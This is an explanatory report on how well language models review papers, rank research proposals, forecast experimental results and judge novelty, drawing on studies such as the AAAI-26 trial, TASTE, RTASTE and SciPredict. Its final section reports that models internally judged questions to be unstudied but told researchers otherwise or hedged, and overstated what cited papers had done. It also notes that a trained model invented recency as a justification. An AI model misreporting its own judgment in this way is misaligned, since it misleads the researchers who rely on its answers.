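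### A model review for every paper at a conference

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, in the autumn of 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system produced all the AI reviews in under a day, for less than $1 per paper.

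The review system examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. This procedure found 64% of the errors planted in papers, compared with 43% for a single prompt.

The organisers surveyed authors and members of the programme committee, who rated reviews on nine criteria by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The 5,834 responses favoured the AI reviews on six criteria and the human reviews on three. These are the largest differences in each direction:

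| Criterion | Difference between AI and human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | AI better by 0.67 |
| Raises points the respondent had not considered | AI better by 0.61 |
| Suggests improvements to the presentation | AI better by 0.54 |
| Overemphasises minor issues | AI worse by 0.38 |
| Contains technical errors itself | AI worse by 0.22 |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | AI worse by 0.11 |

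King and Worthington's audit found the opposite on technical errors, with fewer mistakes in the model's reviews than in the human ones. The results may differ because the AAAI system was about a year older, or because the AAAI respondents reported an impression while the audit checked individual claims.

Participation was voluntary, and everyone knew which reviews came from the AI system. Authors also had a reason to prefer the AI reviews, which had no scores or recommendations, while the human reviews had scores that could lead to a paper's rejection. Authors did favour the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. But resentment over rejection can't fully explain their preference, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

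Committee members' answers suggest that AI and human reviews catch different problems. About 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, and 21% disagreed. About 49% agreed that it had missed points that a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. This supports adding a model's review to the human ones, as AAAI did, rather than replacing them.

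### Why eight models are worth fewer than three reviewers

If one model is about as good as one human reviewer, conference organizers might hope to replace their reviewers with a panel of models. Mueller and colleagues tested this on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. Their eight models came from different families: Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #20*, 2026).

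Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did, and Kimi K3's agreed best. But the panel of eight models did only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'.

A small calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose that every reviewer, human or model, gives a score that is typically off by one point. Averaging several scores helps because some are too high and others too low, and these errors partly cancel. Errors that all the reviewers share don't cancel. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of *r*, the average of *k* reviewers is only as accurate as the average of *n* reviewers with unrelated errors, where

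n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Say that the correlation is 0.1 for humans and 0.35 for models. These numbers are invented, but their ratio is within the range that Mueller and colleagues found. Eight models are then worth 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.35) = 2.3 reviewers with unrelated errors. Three humans are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.1) = 2.5, so they slightly outperform the eight models. Larger panels of models hardly help:

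| Size of panel | Worth, if humans (r = 0.1) | Worth, if models (r = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 2.9 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled about 1,000 items in a quite different task, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. By the same formula, the nine models are worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected less than once. Unanimous agreement among models is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears.

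Together, the eight models' reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The models must have missed many of the same weaknesses, because even if each had independently missed 80% of them, all eight together would have missed only about 17% (0.8⁸).

These figures measure agreement with human reviewers, who can be wrong. Some of the weaknesses the humans raised were probably mistaken, and the main count gives models no credit for real problems that only the models found. If all eight models lowered their scores because of a flaw in a proof that the human reviewers had missed, this would count as a shared error. On the other hand, the figures may overstate how much models would agree with humans on new papers. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) points out that papers and reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024 have been public for years and are probably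 in the models' training data, so the models may remember the reviews.

Conferences usually let reviewers discuss a paper before a senior member, the area chair, makes a recommendation. Mueller and colleagues also simulated the discussion and recommendation stages. When the models read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores. The discussion reduced the disagreement that makes averaging useful and did not correct the errors the models shared.

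The errors also affected the acceptance decisions that models made from the reviews. Nine models acting as area chairs unanimously disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when given AI reviews, and on 5.8% when given the human reviews. For one rejected paper, all nine recommended acceptance after reading the AI reviews, but a majority recommended rejection after reading the human reviews. This comparison somewhat favours the human reviews, since the conference based its decisions on them.

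Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more diverse set of models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging the models from conforming. None both restored the independence of the models' judgments and improved the panel's scores. The researchers recommend using AI reviews to raise concerns, but not letting a panel of models score papers without a human involved.

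### The same paper, ten times

A model can also give the same paper different scores on different runs. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), a news article, describes an October 2026 University of Auckland study in which models reviewed 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. GPT-6-Sol was the most consistent, giving the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for a little over 30%.

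Voss treats this as a failure at "the most basic task", which is too harsh because ten identical scores is a demanding standard. A model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would meet it on only about 57% of papers. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers. A one-point difference can still determine whether a borderline paper is accepted, so a conference that relied on a single run would decide some cases by luck.

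Human committees' decisions also depend a lot on luck. According to *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020), the 2014 NeurIPS experiment with two committees implied that only 43% of accepted papers would be accepted again if the process were repeated. The two committees had different members, whereas the Auckland study repeated the same model, so the results aren't directly comparable.

Models can also be consistent without being accurate. In *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026), models judged published papers on two tasks, with ten runs on 100 samples for each. Agreement between runs was high, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.885 on one task and 0.760 on the other (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). One model with one style of prompt gave the same answers in every run but was right 28% of the time.

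Taking a majority vote over the ten runs raised accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average, and it beat a single run in only 6 of 32 combinations of model and prompt on one task and 8 of 32 on the other. Repeated runs of one model share even more of their errors than different models do, so a vote mostly repeats the model's usual answer. Rerunning a model can show that a paper is near the model's threshold for acceptance, but it won't reveal a flaw that the model consistently misses.

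### What happens when an organisation uses the criticism

GiveWell, which researches charities and directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to them, has used language models to criticise its work. One model summarised recent academic literature on a health programme. A second model then read the summary and GiveWell's analysis, listed 20 to 30 possible criticisms and selected the best 15. GiveWell used this approach in six areas of grantmaking.

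About 85% of the criticisms were either unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions or based on a misunderstanding. Models did not help pick out the good ones, so researchers spent about 75 minutes sifting through the list for each programme. If each list had 15 criticisms, about two would be worth pursuing, and each would take about half an hour to find.

Some of those were valuable. One was that a syphilis programme might achieve less than expected if untreated partners reinfect patients, and the model pointed to relevant studies. Another was that some children recover from severe malnutrition without treatment, which could make treatment look more effective than it is. The models were most useful on topics GiveWell had researched less, and added little on insecticide-treated bed nets, which it had already studied thoroughly. They also produced specific estimates without a sound basis, such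 as a 15–25% reduction in cost-effectiveness.

Four or five months later, GiveWell's rough guess was that about 30% of criticisms might now be relevant, but it had not repeated the test systematically. It also had not rigorously compared the results with what a researcher could find in the same 75 minutes of reading the literature, which is the comparison that matters for deciding whether to use a model.

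GiveWell's figure and King and Worthington's 5.5% error rate measure different things, although GiveWell's looks much worse, because an accurate criticism can still make no difference to a conclusion. Models seem to be better at making accurate criticisms than at identifying important ones. The AAAI respondents also complained that the reviews raised minor issues, and *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* finds that models draw many of the weaknesses they report from papers' appendices.

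Model reviews may be more useful when they contain fewer comments. On its developers' own benchmark, CMU Paper Reviewer averaged 4.7 comments per paper and scored 95.5% on precision, the share of comments that count as correct under the benchmark's rules. Two other public tools averaged 11.1 and 18.6 comments and scored below 60%. Of the developers' versions, one that could make up to 15 comments had the best overall score, which also rewards finding more of the problems. A busy researcher might reasonably choose the version with fewer comments, while an author preparing a final draft might prefer the one that finds more problems.

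The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate social science research and publishes their evaluations, which can be used to test a model's comments and ratings together. In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) set out to have GPT-5 Pro evaluate 59 papers that the experts had already assessed. Both the model and the experts rate each paper on criteria such as its methods, the strength of its evidence and its relevance to global priorities. The model must also give its uncertainty about each rating.

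The plan addresses two weaknesses of other comparisons. The experts also predict what tier of journal a paper will reach, so both the experts and the model can later be checked against the actual outcome, though where a paper is published is not a measure of its true quality. A second phase covers papers whose human evaluations are not yet public, so the model can't have seen those evaluations in training.

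### A useful review and a reliable verdict

Most of the criticisms in the lists GiveWell used were useless, but the lists still helped because its researchers could discard the useless ones. An author can do the same with a review. An editor deciding whether to accept a paper needs to know how serious its remaining problems are and whether it is still better than others competing for the same place. A list of accurate comments isn't enough to judge this, particularly if most of them are minor.

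Authors and committee members at AAAI noticed a similar limitation. In their written feedback, they most often criticized the AI reviews for weak judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Only 13.8% of committee members agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, although most respondents who gave an opinion found the reviews useful.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, which also found that letting reviewers use language models had little effect on verdicts. Some reviewers were banned from using the models, and others could use them for limited help. The second group's reviews were 5.5–7% longer, but scores and final decisions were almost the same. The experiment may understate the effect of using models, because 22.5% of survey respondents under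 the ban admitted to using one anyway.

Some ICLR 2026 reviewers appear to have had a model write their entire review, including the score. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares these scores with human ones on 8,015 papers that received both. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%.

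Those percentages show that a conference using only the AI scores would have accepted a noticeably different set of papers. They don't show which scores were closer to the papers' true quality. The people making the decisions had read the reviews and may have given less weight to ones that seemed to come from a model.

The choice of model could change the outcome even more. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) reports that when four models reviewed the same 200 articles from leading journals, they recommended major revision or rejection for between 17.5% and 100% of them, depending on the model. A model that recommends major changes to every paper may still suggest useful ones, but an editor can't use its recommendations to decide which papers to publish.

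Turner would divide the work between models and people in a similar way. He thinks King and Worthington's results justify giving models a larger part in improving papers, but he wants an accountable person to decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal. He also describes how the psychologist Paul Bloom gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a leading journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies. Bloom wrote that he wished he had consulted Claude before submitting. Its advice could have helped him improve the paper whether or not the journal should reject it.

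## Can models pick the research idea that experts prefer or that will work?

Models are still poor at predicting which research proposals experts prefer. On a benchmark of AI safety proposals, the best of 19 models matched experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, and other researchers would score about 77%. Most models are also poor at predicting which ideas will work, although a small model trained on thousands of past results beat a much larger one in the field it was trained on.

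These are different tasks, because experts often like ideas that turn out badly.

### Ideas that looked better on paper

The execution study by Si and colleagues, in which 43 researchers carried out other people's ideas, shows how much opinions can change once results arrive. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had generated the other 24. All of them concerned natural-language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. Experts scored the ideas on paper, and 58 reviewers from a similar population later scored the finished projects without knowing where each idea had come from. These are the average scores out of 10:

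| Measure | Human ideas: before / after | AI ideas: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 / 4.9 | 5.8 / 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 / 4.5 | 5.7 / 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 / 4.8 | 6.0 / 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 / 4.0 | 5.4 / 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone ran an experiment, and lower on every measure afterwards. The human ideas' final lead could be chance, since there were only 43 projects, but the AI ideas' larger drop in scores is statistically significant on all four measures. An evaluator that perfectly reproduced the experts' first scores would have recommended the AI ideas.

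The ideas came from an earlier study by the same team, which also tested how well 2024 models could judge them. The task was to distinguish ideas that reviewers had rated in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter. One half of the reviewers agreed with the other half 56.1% of the time. The best model evaluator, which used Claude 3.5 to compare ideas in pairs, agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time, and a GPT-4o version agreed 45% of the time. On the same measure, reviewers of finished ICLR 2024 papers about language models agreed 71.9% of the time, so much of the disagreement over ideas probably comes from having no results to look at.

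### Building a benchmark from experts who disagree

Baig and colleagues published TASTE in August 2026 to test whether newer models share experts' preferences. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to a four-month fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. The final collection had 45 questions with three proposals each. The proposals are about 280 words long and describe a problem in AI safety, the research questions, what the project would deliver and the planned approach.

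Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Each set of three proposals had four reviewers. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers who compared the same two proposals agreed 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept a preference only if the researcher was still strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Among proposals written for the same question, 19 of 353 preferences met both conditions. The team got many more pairs by comparing proposals written for different questions, then limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

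The right answer for each pair is the proposal that one researcher preferred. To estimate how often other experts would agree, the team used scores from researchers who had read the same proposals but had not discussed them with the first researcher. Two proposals for different questions often had no other reader in common, so the team drew a score for each one separately and checked which was higher. The 77% is therefore an estimate of how often a composite of several experts would agree with the first researcher. It also depends on which pairs the ten-appearance limit removed, and it ranged from 70% to 82% when the team made part of that choice at random.

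Experts initially disagreed on most pairs of proposals, which left no shared preference for a model to match, so TASTE tests only large differences that somebody felt sure about. One researcher also supplied about 40% of the answers, so a model could do fairly well by matching that person's preferences.

Only some of the researchers' disagreements were matters of taste. Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 of them by cause, using transcripts of the discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct mistakes like these. In 21% the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and ease of completion, which rereading the proposal would not settle. The largest group, at 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and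 an experiment could settle many of these disagreements.

Discussion seems to have improved the judgments. Strongly confident preferences matched those of researchers outside the discussion 59% of the time before it and 68% afterwards, while averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%. Each figure is based on only 44 to 70 preferences, so the improvement could be partly luck.

A small trial illustrates how unpredictable expert selection can be. In December 2025, the team had another model-based system write 40 proposals, then entered the two they liked best in the selection round for the fellowship. The selectors didn't know a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last.

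### Nineteen models on the same pairs

With each model at its highest completed reasoning setting, Fable 5 scored 60% on TASTE, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in last place, 41%.

The leading score is less impressive than it looks. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the best of 19 models guessing independently would typically score about 60%. The models' choices are surely not independent, which would lower that figure, but the pairs share proposals, which would raise it by making scores more variable.

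Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did better than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum. With more reasoning, it also rose from 46% to 58% when the model scored each proposal alone and the researchers compared the scores afterwards. No other model improved with more reasoning in both formats. When the team removed the four proposals that appeared most often, Fable 5 scored 62% on the remaining 52 pairs and the human estimate fell to about 70%, so the gap between the model and humans may be narrower than in the headline figures.

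A commenter on the forum post by Baig and colleagues objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The schedule allowed the researchers about 6 minutes to read each proposal and 4 to discuss it, and Fable 5 wrote a fairly short response without searching the web. This is a fair criticism of TASTE as a measure of considered judgment, but it matters less if the aim is to imitate a quick first screening.

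### Instructions, examples and order

A scoring guide helped most models. The guide told the human researchers what each score from 1 to 5 meant and which weaknesses to ignore. The team also tried giving models the researchers' scores and comments on other proposals. These are the results for five models:

| Model | Neither | Guide | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
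| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |

Kimi K3's 66% is higher than any model's headline result, but Baig and colleagues chose to report scores with the guide alone. They read the models' explanations and found that the examples had encouraged shortcuts. In one explanation, the model described a researcher as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3" and listed the kinds of project to which this person had given a rare 4. Such details may help a model predict one person's scores, but they are much less useful for judging whether a proposal is good.

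Small changes in the task also moved scores by more than the gaps between most models. In the main prompt, the team asked each model to predict a particular researcher's preference. When the team asked for the model's own preference instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. One pair is worth about one percentage point, so rankings based on differences of this size are unreliable.

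Swapping the order of two proposals changed Fable 5's stated probabilities by an average of 4 percentage points and Qwen3.7-Max's by 25. Some of this was randomness, since Qwen3.7-Max's probabilities also changed by 16 points when it saw the same pair again in the same order. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower on the benchmark, even though their probabilities were averaged across the two orders before scoring.

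Showing models the question that a proposal had been written for caused a more specific problem. The guide instructed raters to treat every proposal as answering its question well enough and to judge the idea itself. But on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, five of the leading models averaged 29%, well below chance. A classifier labeled 42% of the explanations for these pairs as driven by fit with the question, compared with 5% for pairs with different questions.

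On these 18 pairs, hiding the question raised the five models' average to 47%. That removed a bias but left them no better than guessing, though 18 pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Hiding the question didn't help on the other 74 pairs, where Fable 5 scored 69% with the question and 61% without it.

The models may also have weighted the wrong qualities. In a separate test, five of them compared the two proposals in each pair on importance, ease of completion and novelty. Their importance ratings correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings correlated better with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but, for most of the models, hardly at all with their own. A prompt that gave novelty more weight might therefore raise scores on TASTE, but because so many of the answers came from one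 researcher, the improvement might only reflect a better fit to that person's preferences.

### Agents that forecast their own experiments

Testing forecasts against results avoids the problem of disagreement among experts, but someone has to run the experiments, including those that look unpromising. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) compared models' forecasts with the results of 415 small experiments that research agents had proposed. It tested six models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

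Each agent read a recent NLP paper and its code, searched the literature and proposed five experiments. For each experiment, it chose a measure and a threshold, such as an improvement of at least 5 percentage points, and estimated the probability that the result would meet the threshold. It then ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. Either Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, working separately, tried to carry out each experiment, and 412 produced a result.

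Kanke scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the result passes and 0.49 if it fails. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

The agents' forecasts scored 0.192, where lower is better. Predicting the pass rate from the other papers every time would have scored 0.240, so the forecasts were informative. But reading the code and searching the literature gave the agents no clear advantage. A new copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five planned experiments, scored just 0.006 worse, a difference that could easily be chance. The average of all six models' forecasts, also made from the paper and plans alone, scored 0.179,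 so a lab that wanted forecasts would do better to ask several models than to rely on the agent that had the idea.

The comparison may understate what an agent learns from its own reading. Each plan had to be detailed enough for a separate model to carry out, so it already contained much of what the agent had worked out.

The agents' rankings were less useful than their forecasts. Three models audited the completed experiments, and the agent's first choice matched their favourite of the five 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. However, the agents strongly tended to give the top rank to the experiment they had written first, and always picking that experiment worked about as well. The agent's first choice was also no more likely than a random one to be sound, valuable and new.

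Those first experiments tended to be obvious. Kanke asked all six models to list ten natural follow-ups to each paper, and 61% of the experiments written first appeared on one of the lists, compared with 35% of those written fifth. On one paper, about a method for faster text generation, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 all began with the same experiment, a check of an argument in the appendix, whether they worked alone or in a team.

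The agents' rankings also partly reflected how likely an experiment was to pass its own threshold. Their first choices passed 47% of the time, compared with 29% for their last choices. Researchers may not want this, because they can learn more from a surprising failure than from an expected success. Model reviewers judged that half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

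Whether a result passed could depend on an arbitrary choice of threshold. Four agents or teams tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. Reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis, but the three with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed and the one with a threshold of 8 failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol generally set stricter tests than the two large Claude models. Of their sound experiments, 25% passed, compared with 52% of the Claude models', but because the tests differed, the pass rates can't show which models had better ideas.

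No person forecast the results or ranked the experiments, so the study doesn't show whether a human researcher would have done better. The auditors were also language models, two of them among the six being tested, and they judged the value of each experiment after seeing its result. Like the agents, they tended to favour obvious follow-ups, and this shared preference may explain some of their agreement with the agents. The agents also knew that every experiment would go ahead, so they had less reason to rank carefully than someone who could fund only one.

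### Knowing which experiments are predictable

Experiments in the natural sciences are often more expensive to repeat, so a good forecast would be more useful there. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The experiments came from studies that appeared after March 2025, too late for the models to have learned the results in training, and web search was turned off. For each experiment, the model received a description of the set-up and the measurements, then predicted the outcome by choosing between options, writing a short explanation or giving a number.

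The 15 models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. Human experts, each working in their own specialty, averaged about 20%. Some models did slightly better than the experts, but both scored very low. Multiple-choice questions with three or four options made up 40% of the test, so guessing on those and getting everything else wrong would score roughly 10% to 13%. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

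More importantly, only the experts could tell when their predictions were likely to be right. Experts and models rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% when they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

An expert could therefore skip some experiments with reasonable confidence, but not many. If experts were right 80% of the time on their most predictable cases and 20% overall, those cases can't have made up more than about a quarter of the total. Models were also more accurate on the tasks that the experts considered predictable, so a lab could have a scientist decide which questions are suitable for forecasting before asking a model.

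Missing knowledge explains only a small part of the models' errors. When Sehwag and colleagues supplied background facts chosen by experts, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average. Most of the models did better with the full list of facts than with a shorter list that left out the facts they already knew, so reminding a model of what it knows seems to help. When the models wrote their own background notes first, most did worse than with no notes. The notes often contained irrelevant details or false assumptions, which suggests that forecasting is hard partly because it requires choosing the relevant knowledge.

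### Training models on past results

Training can make models much better at forecasting which research ideas within a field will succeed. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* describes a system that combines a tool for finding related work with a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas from AI papers. On new pairs from NLP, the system picked the more successful idea 64.4% of the time, far more often than the 25 human experts who tried the same task. On the full test set, it was right 77% of the time. OpenAI's o3, without this training, did no better than guessing even when it had the same related papers.

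The test used papers published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so the system could not have remembered the answers. The comparison with experts also suggests a risk in using human opinion as the target, since training on the experts' predictions would have taught the model to repeat their mistakes.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* took the approach further with 11,488 pairs and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers collected the pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. They removed the results and the methods' names from the descriptions. As in *Tampered ML*, a model got credit for a pair only if it was right in both orders:

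| Model | NLP pairs | Pairs from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 46.0% |

The untrained model scored below the 25% expected from guessing because it often chose the same position when the order of the ideas was swapped. But a model that chose the same idea in both orders would score 50% by guessing, so the results for other fields are poor. In those fields, training may have taught the model to choose consistently without teaching it which ideas were better. The 77.1% score on NLP pairs is well above both 25% and 50%.

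The other fields included speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, and the papers were from 2024 or later, so it is impossible to separate the effect of a new subject from that of a later date. The result was more encouraging on the pairs from the GPT-4.1 study, which a different team had collected from various areas of AI. Another version of the trained Qwen model got 67.5% of those pairs right in both orders, so it must have learned something that applied beyond the original leaderboards.

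### Better judgment or the habits of a field?

Some of what the trained models learned may be only patterns in past research. The leaderboard study split the ideas on each leaderboard into training and test sets. No idea was in both, but the model could still learn which kinds of method usually did well on a particular benchmark. Nearly all versions of the trained model also did better on the easiest pairs when the newer idea was the winner. One version, trained by rewarding correct answers, began to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent", even when neither description gave a date.

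Newer methods often beat older ones, so favoring the newer method is a reasonable rule for sorting old papers. It is much less useful for choosing between two new proposals. Leaderboards also mostly omit ideas that failed too badly to be published, which are the ones a lab most needs to avoid.

It is hard to tell from the model's written reasoning what it has learned. The version with the best NLP score gave only an answer. Another version, trained with rewards for the answer and the response format, stopped giving reasons. When the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. Other versions wrote coherent explanations and still scored about 71%, but those explanations may not have caused the correct predictions.

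Training on scientists' opinions has similar benefits and limits. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent preprints. They collected 25,139 sets of ratings in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Scientists rated each hypothesis on its novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and on their willingness to pursue it.

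Scores from untrained model judges correlated weakly with these ratings, at no more than 0.35 on any dimension. The judges, all now old models, were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of o4-mini that could search for sources. They gave nearly everything a fairly good score, while the scientists scored weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores hardly spread their ratings out.

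Bao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. In biology, the trained model picked the higher-rated hypothesis 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. In social science, the figures were 64%, 62% and 67%. The researchers note that these figures exceed the 61% agreement between reviewers in a large collection of conference papers. The comparison is rough because the reviewers were judging different work, and the model had to predict how one scientist had ranked two hypotheses about their own research.

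The model learned more than a general sense of quality. A version trained only on novelty scored between 41% and 49% at predicting feasibility, so judging novelty is different from judging feasibility. Versions trained on one field did slightly better in that field than a general version, which suggests that standards differ between fields.

But scientists have some preferences that a good evaluator perhaps should not copy. The respondents were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, even though they rated them as less novel. A hypothesis's probability of being true influenced their willingness more than its novelty or feasibility did. An evaluator trained to predict what scientists would pursue would probably learn the same caution. Bao and colleagues warn that their model has learned current taste and will need updating as fields change.

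Citations are another signal from the research community and are easy to collect. *TastyBench*, an early research update from 2025, tested whether models could predict which papers would gain citations faster. The leading models at the time did badly, but *TastyBench* also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research. Training on them could teach a model which topics are fashionable.

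Results are a better training signal than opinions for finding ideas that work, because an unpopular idea can still win on a benchmark. But results still reflect a field's habits, since researchers choose which ideas to test, which benchmarks to use and which results to publish. In a more demanding test, a trained model would choose among new proposals in a field it hasn't seen, and researchers would then run all of them, including those it rejected. The leaderboard study did not test whether using its model to shortlist ideas would lead to better research.

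## Can models judge whether an idea is new, and does style sway them?

Current models can usually tell whether anyone has studied a particular research question, but they often don't tell the researcher plainly. In November 2026, Zyskind gave GPT-6 Astra 40 questions that nobody had studied. When it had to answer yes or no, it judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but in its ordinary answers it stated this plainly for only 8%.

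Models are much worse at grading how new an idea is. Writing style also affects the scores that some small and older models give.

### Measuring the judgment and the answer

Zyskind took the 40 questions from the highest-rated papers at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), using only papers that became public after the models were trained. One question was whether a language model can use a few of a person's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share.

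Each model responded to each question twice, in separate sessions. For the ordinary answer, the prompt came from a researcher about to start a project who asked whether anyone had studied the question. The model could search papers from before the conference deadline, but not the paper that answered the question. For the direct judgment, the model received the papers it had found earlier and had to reply yes or no, with a probability. Astra replied no for 98% of the questions.

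The 8% comes from a stricter measure. Two language models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, labelled each ordinary answer "studied", "hedged" or "open". An answer counted as open only if it said the question was unstudied and its description of earlier work was consistent with that. In many answers, Astra called the question open but then described related papers as having done most of the research, and these answers counted as hedged. The other 92% therefore includes hedged answers as well as those that said the question had already been studied.

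GPT-6 Sol's answer to the privacy question began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." But its direct judgment was that no one had studied the question, with a 30% probability that someone had.

| Model | Judged unstudied | Stated it plainly | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
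| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

All 40 questions were open, so a model that always answered no would have scored 100%. Zyskind therefore also tested the models on 100 questions, 32 of which had been studied. Most of the open ones were published questions that had one or two core parts changed or were moved to a distant field. With studied and open questions weighted equally, the models were 89% to 99% accurate, so they could distinguish the two.

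No human checked the labels on the ordinary answers. The two labelling models agreed on 87% of answers overall, but on only 78% in a version of the COLM test that supplied the papers.

### Why new work sounds old

The errors are mostly in one direction and arise when a paper nearly answers a question. When a question had been studied and the model had the paper that answered it, 88% to 100% of ordinary answers stated this plainly.

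Zyskind gave the models open questions with four related papers, then replaced only the closest paper with one that merely shared the topic. The share of answers that hedged fell from 61% to 33%. Astra's share fell from 70% to 18%, although in both cases it judged just 5% of the questions to be already studied. The close paper therefore changed what Astra wrote but not its judgment. Hedging changed much less in the three Claude models, perhaps because they could recall most of the removed papers.

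The models also exaggerated how much those papers had done. In their answers to the COLM questions, they described 43 cited papers as answering the question or differing from it in just one core part. Astra, grading the papers without seeing the answers, rejected 34 of these descriptions. When the models checked each paper separately, they also rejected 31 of those 34.

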